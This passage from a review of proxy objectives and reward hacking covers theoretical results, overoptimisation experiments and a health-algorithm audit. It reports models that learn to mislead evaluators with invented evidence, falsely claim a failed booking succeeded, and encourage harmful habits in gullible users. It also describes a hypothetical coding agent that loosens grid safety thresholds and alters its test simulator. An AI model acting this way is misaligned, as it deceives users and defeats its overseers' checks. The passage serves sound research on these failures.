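The proof is only as convincing as the claim that nothing could make up for losing the feature. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. The department could probably accept slightly less significant papers in exchange for many more of them, but no number of worthless papers would leave its research better than it is now. The claim seems right for significance but less so for courtesy in a support assistant, since a rude assistant that fixed every fault might well be an improvement on a polite one that fixes 60% of them. The mathematics cannot settle such cases, so a developer has to judge them, and they involve extreme states that the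 developer has probably never seen.

All these results describe the long run, once optimisation has settled, and don't show how soon value starts to fall. The robot could cut beauty first, making value fall immediately, or it could start by using up its spare resources. Real training usually stops well before the proxy reaches its maximum. Neth acknowledges this limitation and accepts that optimising a proxy can improve things in the short run.

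### Hackability

Another line of theory compares policies instead of states. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ for which

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′)

where *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. The support company's two replies are a pair of this kind, since approval clicks favour reply A and solved problems favour reply B. A tie under one of the functions does not count as a reversal.

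Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy simpler than the true reward will rank some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward if the system can use any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose its actions at random with any probabilities. There are two exceptions, neither of much use. One of the reward functions may give every policy the same total, in which case it offers no guidance. Or the two may rank all policies identically, in which case the proxy has not simplified anything that matters.

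Suppose an assistant can give a full fix, a partial fix or a useless reply, worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to the customer (invented figures). The proxy is a survey question asking whether the assistant helped, which scores 1, 1 and 0. If the assistant has to give the same reply every time, the proxy never prefers a worse reply to a better one. It merely fails to distinguish a full fix from a partial one. Now let the assistant mix its replies:

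| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full fix 90% of the time, useless reply 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partial fix every time | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. The general proof uses the same idea. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and the reward function sets the weights. If two reward functions set genuinely different weights, and the policy can change by arbitrarily small amounts in any direction, then some small change will raise one total and lower the other.

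Skalse and colleagues prove that the theorem applies even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, so neither restriction helps. For example, an assistant that gives a full fix 99% of the time and a useless reply otherwise is close to the maximum, with 0.99 on both measures, but the proxy still ranks it below one that always gives partial fixes.

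Finite sets of policies are different because there are gaps between the policies. If a designer gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair, the pair's total rewards must become equal before the order switches. Stopping at the first tie gives a proxy that ranks some policies equally when the true reward doesn't, but reverses no pair. The survey question does this for the three fixed replies. When policies can vary continuously, some pair reverses as soon as the reward starts to change.

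Skalse and colleagues claimed that a useful proxy of this kind exists for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this claim, which fails if the policies all lie along one line, meaning they differ only in how far they go in a single direction. For example, with only two policies, if one is truly better, any proxy that distinguishes them must either agree with the true ranking or reverse it. The paper treats this as a minor oversight because the exception is easy to rule out.

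Even where such proxies exist, a designer cannot freely choose which distinctions to drop. In an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions could produce only 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the policies. For each of the 12, a proxy could tie only two of the six pairs without making all four policies equal. The guarantee also has little relevance to language models, which normally sample their outputs and so use stochastic policies.

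### How bad a reversal is

Hackability is a very demanding test. *Correlated Proxies* criticises it for ruling out every proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues grant that it is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if no training process would find the policies involved. For example, a designer need not worry if a dishwashing robot's reward undervalues some policy that solves climate change but leaves the plates dirty.

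The test also does not measure the size of the loss. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that hackability does not show whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful, let alone catastrophic. If the partial fix in the example above were worth 0.99 instead of 0.5, the survey question would still be hackable, but preferring partial fixes to full ones would reduce the value to the customer by only 0.01.

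They propose measuring the damage on a scale between two reference points. The baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with what people want, such as a world whose contents change at random. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

*V* ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

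In one example, an agent moves around a small grid with one place to seek and one to avoid. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half. A robot that broke a vase would perform just below the baseline and have a degree close to 0, while one that undid everything people had built would have a degree close to 1.

This gives theorists a way to state how bad an outcome is, but it does not make any outcome more or less likely. The argument that the orthogonal value is terrible is also informal. It relies mostly on an example from the game Minecraft, in which a randomly generated world almost certainly contains no cities or parks.

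### Fixed objectives and catastrophe

An earlier paper by the same group, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will tend to cause a catastrophe. The argument depends on these premises:

- The developer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment, and never revises it.
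- The objective scores outcomes, not the actions that lead to them.
- The agent learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected score.
- Any particular outcome will probably turn out to be unattainable, so the objective has to rank a great many alternatives correctly.
- Learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other, and which outcomes are good is unrelated to which are attainable.
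- Acting at random is fairly harmless, but competently pursuing an arbitrary goal is not.

A hypothetical coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid illustrates the danger of leaving something out of an objective. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An agent acting at random would be very unlikely to manage either step.

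The main theorem puts a lower limit on how much information about the true reward the objective must contain to be safe:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest probability that a capable agent could attain any given outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* measures the gap between acceptable performance, *V*, and ε, a figure slightly above the average result of pursuing an arbitrary goal. In bits,

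*D* = *V* log₂(*V*/ε) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − ε))

If, for illustration, *V* = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, then *D* is about 2.33 bits. If *p* is one in a million, the objective must contain at least 2.3 million bits about what the developer wants. A person's choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit, so the developer would need more than two million comparisons. If *p* is one in a billion, the developer would need more than two billion comparisons.

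Two million comparisons would be expensive but not absurd, so the strength of the conclusion depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives. But *D* depends on how hard it is to pick out any acceptable outcome, not on the length of a full description. If one outcome in a trillion were acceptable, picking one out would take only about 40 bits.

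The fifth premise is the hardest to accept because it implies that someone who learns that one blackout is bad has learned nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues relax it by grouping similar outcomes, so that the agent can generalise within a group but not between groups. They argue that the requirement may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If attainability instead varied independently within a group, a group of ten million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, would almost certainly contain one that was. The factor 1/*p* would then fall from a million to about 1.

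They also show that a weaker agent can be useful. Under mild conditions, for any limit on how much information an objective may contain, some objective within that limit will improve on the starting point if the agent optimises it gently enough. The proof does not show a developer how to find that objective or the right level of optimisation.

Marklund and colleagues have since called one of the reference points in an early version of this paper problematic. That reference point was the value achieved by a highly capable agent pursuing a goal unrelated to human preferences, and whether that value is catastrophic depends on non-obvious facts about the environment. The newer orthogonal value avoids this problem because it doesn't refer to an agent. The theorem about information still uses the older reference point.

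### Whether there is a true objective to miss

Most of these proofs compare the proxy with a true value function that the developer has but cannot write down. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues explicitly assume that designers could in principle specify their own preferences given enough time, so any uncertainty comes only from not yet having done so.

Many developers may not have such preferences to specify. The essay-scoring director whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed changed the measure after noticing that the model almost never gave top marks. The director may have wanted top marks to be attainable all along, or may have formed that preference on seeing the results. In the second case, the original measure did not leave out a preference the director already had.

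The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Suppose a developer cannot rank a blunt, quick assistant against a courteous, slow one. If the two were equal, making the quick one a second faster would make it the better choice, but often it does not seem to. Other philosophers explain such cases as incomparability or vagueness. On any of these explanations, such cases are hard to represent with a value function, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

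The results differ in how much they require of true value:

| Result or condition | What it requires of true value |
|---|---|
| Unmentioned features fall to their floors | Nothing |
| Minimal Balance | A set of best states |
| Actual Balance | An ordering, which may be incomplete |
| Compactness | A numerical scale, though its zero and unit are arbitrary |
| Hackability | A numerical reward that adds up over time and can be averaged over chance |
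| The limit on information | A numerical reward for each outcome, and a probability for each reward function the developer might have |

The first row is the most secure because the proof that unmentioned features fall to their minimum values uses only the proxy and the resource limit. It holds even if there is no fact about what is best. The other rows matter when someone wants to call the result bad.

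Hackability is defined by comparing policies, and an ordering of replies is not always enough to make those comparisons. A developer who can rank the three replies, but can't say how much better one is than another, could not tell whether a policy that gives a full fix 90% of the time is worse than one that always gives a partial fix.

If the top candidates are on a par, there may be no best state, meaning one that is at least as good as every other. This is a problem for Minimal Balance, even though Neth asks only that some states be best, which appears to be a very weak requirement. Without best states, the condition holds trivially because nothing can violate it, and the conclusion that the proxy misses the best states is empty.

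Actual Balance works better when the ordering has gaps. It requires only that the starting state be better than every achievable state in which the feature is at its floor. Suppose the designer in Neth's example cannot say exactly how much beauty is worth, but is sure that a unit of it is worth between half a unit and two units of happiness. One state then counts as better than another only if it is better at every exchange rate in that range. The start at (3, 3) is better than the final state whenever a unit of beauty is worth more than about 0.42 units of happiness. That is true across the whole range, so the start counts as better. The start at (2, 2) is better only if a unit of beauty is worth more than about 1.12 units of happiness, which is inside the range, so the designer cannot say whether the robot has made things better or worse.

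Chang would not accept a range of exchange rates as a full account of parity, because she thinks parity is a distinct relation between options, not a gap in someone's preferences. But the two views have similar practical effects. Where all the rankings the developer would accept agree, a proxy can be clearly wrong. A committee whose members want different things can likewise look for where their rankings agree.

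The support company's choice of reply A is a proxy failure if only solved problems count. Reply A gains 15 points of approval and loses 15 points of solved problems, so if approval also has some value of its own, reply A is worse only if a point of approval is worth less than a point of solved problems. A company that would accept valuing a point of approval at anywhere from half to double a point of solved problems has no settled ranking of the two replies, so choosing by approval clicks can't contradict its ranking.

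## Experiments that vary the proxy and the strength of optimisation

In a simulation, researchers can write the true reward, so they can measure exactly how far a proxy departs from it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments: a traffic simulator, a model of a COVID outbreak, a simulator of blood glucose in a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. In each case they made the agent's neural network 100 to 10,000 times larger and recorded how the proxy and true rewards changed.

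### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues sort the flaws into three kinds. A misweighted reward counts the right things in the wrong proportions, as when a traffic reward penalises lane changes too lightly. A reward with the wrong ontology uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed in place of commute time. A reward with the wrong scope covers only part of the system, for example by measuring speed only near a junction.

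Rewarding average speed produced the clearest failure. The agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. In an invented example, 19 cars are on the highway at 30 metres per second and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it never moves, the average is 28.5, even counting the stopped car. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones learned to stop cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed and left the passengers in those cars stuck.

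| Kind of flaw | Proxies tested | Lowered the true reward | Lowered it abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong ontology | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Wrong scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Nine cases are too few to show that misweighting is the safer mistake. The count also depends on how an agent becomes more capable. In Riverraid, a reward that under-penalised jerky movement did no harm as networks grew, but when training ran longer, the true reward rose and then fell.

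The abrupt cases matter most to a developer who extrapolates from tests on a series of agents. Pan and colleagues call them phase transitions. At some size, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward drops with little warning. The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards (one that Pan and colleagues treated as trustworthy in the merging task had a single layer of four units), so a developer can't use the sizes at which behaviour changed to predict when a language model's behaviour might change.

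Two of the five failures are debatable. One is in the COVID model, where the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. A public health official might have welcomed this result. It counts as a failure only because the true reward includes the unpopularity of restricting people before they can see an outbreak.

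In the glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost to a patient who struggles to pay. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks reduced risk, but their extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved. A well-insured patient would probably still prefer the larger networks. The traffic results are better evidence of proxy failure, since hardly anyone would want a car to stay on the ramp indefinitely.

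### The overoptimisation curve

Agents in simulators optimise hand-written rewards, whereas developers of language models usually optimise a learned reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied how the true reward changes as optimisation gets stronger. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges.

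The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of outputs and labelled the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

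They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* outputs and the proxy picks one. The gold scores followed these curves:

- best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

*R* is the average gold score, with the starting model's score set to zero. *d* is the distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. α controls how steeply the score climbs at first, and β controls how strongly it bends back down. Both are fitted values that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy model's size and training data.

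The best-of-*n* curve peaks where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero. That happens at *d* = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so each distance corresponds to a number of outputs. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2:

| Outputs to choose from, *n* | Distance, *d* | Gold score |
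|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The first ten outputs bring most of the benefit, and going far past the peak lowers the score only slightly. In this example, the score would not return to zero until a distance of 5, which would take about 200 billion outputs.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the score is β*d*, and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Training can reach such distances because each update starts from the model produced by the previous one.

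Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable, since it implies an infinitely steep climb at the start, which cannot be right. The researchers kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well, or needed an extra parameter.

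Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so their scores fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times did not help. Optimising a 6-billion-parameter language model instead of a 1.2-billion one hardly moved the peak. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early, in that it limited how far the model moved but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

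Distance was also a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning covered far more distance than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, presumably because some of the changes it made had nothing to do with reward. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy scores.

### What a synthetic gold standard leaves out

The gold model is itself a proxy for human judgement. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because the experiment measures the gap between two reward models but not how far the gold model departs from human judgement.

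One of the paper's examples shows the difference. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten outputs, the proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 outputs, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. These two scores fit common sense. But from 30,000 outputs, the proxy picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold curve for this riddle therefore ends at its highest point, with an answer that most people would mark wrong.

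One riddle is weak evidence, but the published curves average over many prompts. However, the proxy and gold models share an architecture, and the proxy was trained on the gold model's labels, so they may make some of the same mistakes. Where they do, the measured decline will be smaller than the one people would see.

### What later work confirmed and revised

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) checked whether the same decline occurs with this method. They measured how often GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the trained model's outputs. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

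A quadratic in *d*, the shape Gao found for best-of-*n*, fitted about as well. The rise and fall therefore seems to occur across methods, though the exact formula remains uncertain. Correcting for output length during training did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so length is not the whole explanation.

Gao and colleagues also could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, and they reveal nothing about any others. The best a developer can do is to pick the best relevant response among those, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly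 as the number of draws grows. Their limit on the gain in true reward is

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)))

where *K* is the KL divergence the developer allows and *p* is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If *M* is 300,000 and *p* is 1% (an invented figure), the logarithm is about 8.7. Allowing a divergence above 8.7 then cannot raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

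To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-*n* reached for any *n*.

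This peak rose roughly with the square root of log *M*. For the smallest proxy, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, which is not significantly less, and it fitted slightly better when the researchers made the labels noisy. With noise-free labels, the square root of log *M* fitted better for the two larger proxies.

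Repeating the improvement gained by going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 150 million comparisons if the result improves with log *M*, and about 1.2 billion if it improves with the square root of log *M*. Either way, collecting more preference data soon becomes an expensive way to improve the result.

Aouad and colleagues did not use human judges or train a policy. They also chose the best *n* using the gold scores. A developer has no gold scores, so they would probably stop too early or too late and gain less than the reported peak.

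### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested with human participants whether training on approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), misleads people. They used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The correct answer came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, a program counted as correct if it passed all of a benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

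Wen and colleagues first trained models with 7 billion parameters to imitate good answers, as a baseline, then trained them further by reinforcement learning. For reading, they tried two reward models, one built from judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' outputs. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests.

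Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which model had produced an output. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, but approval rose:

| Setting | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after |
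|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time on a choice between two answers, which is worse than chance. They were not trying less hard, since the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. According to the evaluators' comments, the trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

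Time pressure probably contributed. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, too long to read carefully in three minutes. Evaluators therefore had to rely largely on the argument, which was what training had improved.

### A dispute about the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend Wen's work and found serious faults in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). The reward models in the reading task scored the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The model being trained was given only about the first 480 tokens of each passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86–88% did not contain enough information to answer the question.

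A model in that position can do little except guess and argue well. In the replication of the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then re-ran the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in Wen's version it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. Wen defended not showing the full passage by saying that human judges in earlier research had not seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that Wen's paper never mentions the restriction.

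The re-analysis seriously weakens the reading result as evidence about ordinary training, but it does not support Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing text alone caused the reward hacking. When they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy did not fall but stayed near chance, which is not reward hacking by their own definition. The choice of model or the added reasoning must therefore have mattered too.

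That run also resembles what Wen reported, with the reward rising while correctness barely moved. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would have found that run's answers more persuasive. They also did not repeat the experiments with the task-specific reward model or the programming task. Wen's figures still show that people accepted more wrong answers from the models in that study, but it is now doubtful that a careful developer would produce such models.

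### Training on feedback from users

Micah Carroll, one of the critics, had earlier helped to lead a study that also had alarming results. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

The study covered four settings: conversations about personal problems, help with bookings, advice about a risky choice, and political questions. It started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all cases. A language model simulated the users. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained on them.

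Within a few rounds, the model learned harmful ways of pleasing users. In the booking setting, the tool failed in a way users could not see. Admitting the error earned poor ratings, so the model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage destructive habits in users who wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues thought it unrealistic that every troubled user would reward this, so they made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify and encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice.

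Even if only 2% of users are gameable, the incentive remains, because a model that can tell the groups apart can give harmful advice to that 2% without lowering its ratings from the other 98%. The harmful advice is also hard to notice. A developer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a gameable user, and would otherwise usually see only two or three.

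The set-up made the targeting easier than it might be in practice. The researchers described each user's background to the model, and the descriptions of gameable users implied that these users were gullible or over-dependent. Real users reveal such traits less clearly, although they may do so over many conversations. In three of the four settings, the simulated ratings came from the same model the researchers were training, so it may have been unusually good at finding what its raters liked. The researchers call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic.

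These results show that the incentive exists and that even a weak training method can teach a model to act on it. They do not show how often this happens in real products. Chandna and colleagues doubt that Wen's experiment reflects ordinary training on paid annotators' ratings, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has already had misleading effects in production. The best-known case is OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025.

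### Training on tests of code

Automatic tests seem safer than approval as a reward because a persuasive argument cannot make a failing program pass. Wen's programming experiment checks this fairly directly, since its reward was based on two tests out of an average of 34.

Wen and colleagues used only two tests because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The two tests were a good proxy for human judgement. Their verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgements, compared with 0.63 between the judgements of two people. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's judgements.

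After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, none of which had appeared in training. The baseline's wrong programs typically failed the first test. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the baseline's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's passed every test the evaluator tried. Training on two simple tests had apparently taught the model to pass simple tests in general.

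The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this was another flaw in the set-up, since it could by itself favour dense code, but they did not test this. It is a plausible rival explanation for the poor readability, but it explains less well why the wrong programs passed tests that the evaluators invented.

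More tests would catch more wrong programs. In further runs, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, and the models became right more often and less misleading when wrong. But even a complete set of tests checks only the result. Wang and colleagues argue that this leaves a model free to guess, or to present invented reasoning alongside a correct answer. A coding agent that can edit files could also interfere with the tests, much as the research agents in Akhbari's account did with their grader.

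Another worry is that a model which learns shortcuts on tests will behave worse elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which apparently harmless shortcuts led to concealment and pretended compliance, some of which survived later safety training. How much we can learn about ordinary training from such experiments depends on how they produced the behaviour. Wen and colleagues point out that in several well-known studies of deceptive models, the researchers designed the rewards to be exploitable or directly trained the models to behave badly.

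Wen's group found one reason for caution about the difference. A method developed by other researchers reads a model's internal activity to detect when it is writing deliberately flawed code. The method worked almost perfectly on a model built to write such code, but an improved version did little better than chance on Wen's model, which nobody had trained to mislead.

### Training on the verdicts of other models

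A developer can also have another language model grade the outputs, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria). This is cheaper than paying people and more flexible than running tests. Wang and colleagues warn that the trained model will learn the grader's blind spots, and that the reward is one step further from what people want because it reflects a model's approximation of their values.

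The dispute over Wen's reading task suggests that what a grader can see may matter as much as how well it judges. The model that Chandna and colleagues trained stayed near chance without the passage and reached 72% with it. They restored the passage to the grader and the model at the same time, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed. But if only the model had received the passage, the grader still could not have told a real quotation from an invented one.

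A rubric would not have solved that problem. Given a criterion such as "supports its answer with evidence from the text", a grader without the text can check only that the answer contains something that looks like evidence, and Wen's trained model was already good at supplying that.

### The measure that stands in for the goal

All these experiments compare the training signal with another measure, which stands in for the intended outcome. That measure can be wrong too:

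| Experiment | Training signal | Measure of the goal | What that measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | A deliberately flawed reward | A reward the researchers define as true | Other people's view of what is best |
| Gao and colleagues | A small reward model | A larger reward model | Mistakes that both models make |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pairs of preferred and rejected outputs | GPT-4's preferences | Faults that GPT-4 does not notice |
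| Wen and colleagues, programming | Two simple tests | All the benchmark's tests | Faults on untested inputs, and poor readability |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Mostly a language model's judgement of the conversation | How real users would respond |

An experiment can reveal a failure only if its measure of the goal is reliable where the training signal is unreliable. If Wen's group had used human approval to measure success in programming, they would have reported a 14.3-point improvement. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity on their manipulative models. Many of the models scored no worse than before training, and some scored better.

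A good result can also look like a failure if the measure of the goal is itself flawed. A patient with generous insurance might say this happened in the glucose experiment. The most convincing results are therefore those where the measure is hard to dispute, such as a car that never merges or a booking that does not exist.

A measure of the goal also loses some of its independence when a developer uses it to make choices. Aouad and colleagues used gold scores to find the best *n*, which is harmless in a study of how high the scores can go. But a developer who kept whichever of 50 trained models a panel of expert reviewers liked best would probably overrate that model. A fair estimate would require a new panel, or at least outputs that the first panel had not judged.

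## Deployed systems: audits, field experiments and developers' own reports

Outsiders can seldom compare a deployed system's proxy with the outcome its developer wanted, because the company that runs the system usually keeps the objective and the data private. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Unusually, they had the tool's predictions, the data behind them and the patients' medical records.

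### Health costs in place of health needs

The tool selects patients for "high-risk care management", in which dedicated nurses and extra appointments help people with complex conditions. These programmes are expensive, so a hospital wants to enrol the patients who will benefit most. Estimating that benefit is difficult because it means predicting how each patient would fare with and without the help. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The tool predicts each patient's health care costs as a proxy for need, which is itself a proxy for benefit. This chain of proxies is much like CarCorp's.

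Cost seemed a sensible choice because sicker patients tend to cost more. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* adds that most health systems want to keep their expenses down. Insurance claims also record what each patient costs, but there is no such record of need.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study of the same problem, points out that the tool predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. A developer who ran an obvious test for racial bias, comparing predicted costs with actual costs for each group, would have found nothing wrong.

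Obermeyer and colleagues compared the predictions with patients' health as well. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. For any outcome *Y* and risk score *R*, they counted the tool as unbiased if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. When *Y* was the number of active chronic conditions, the two sides differed. At the 97th percentile of risk, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active conditions and White patients had 3.8.

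The averages for the whole sample suggest why:

| Average per patient per year | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Active chronic conditions | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |
| Outpatient visits | 4.94 | 4.31 |
| Emergency visits | 0.19 | 0.35 |

Black patients had 58% more active conditions, but their care cost only 12% more. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to unequal access to care, which fits the figures for visits. Care for a patient who misses routine appointments costs less that year, so the tool gives a lower score to someone who may be getting worse.

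Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of the patients above the threshold for automatic enrolment, so a hospital that checked only how many Black patients the tool selected would probably have been reassured. The researchers estimated what the share should have been by running a simulation, described in NIHCM's *Research Insights*. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share to 46.5%.

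That figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a real tool would achieve, because the swap used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which can't be known in advance. A count of conditions is also a proxy for need, since it counts mild hypertension and heart failure equally. The finding of bias doesn't depend on the count, because at the same risk score Black patients also showed more signs of uncontrolled illness.

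The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the target variable: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or active chronic conditions. Each model also predicted the other two models' targets reasonably well. But Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

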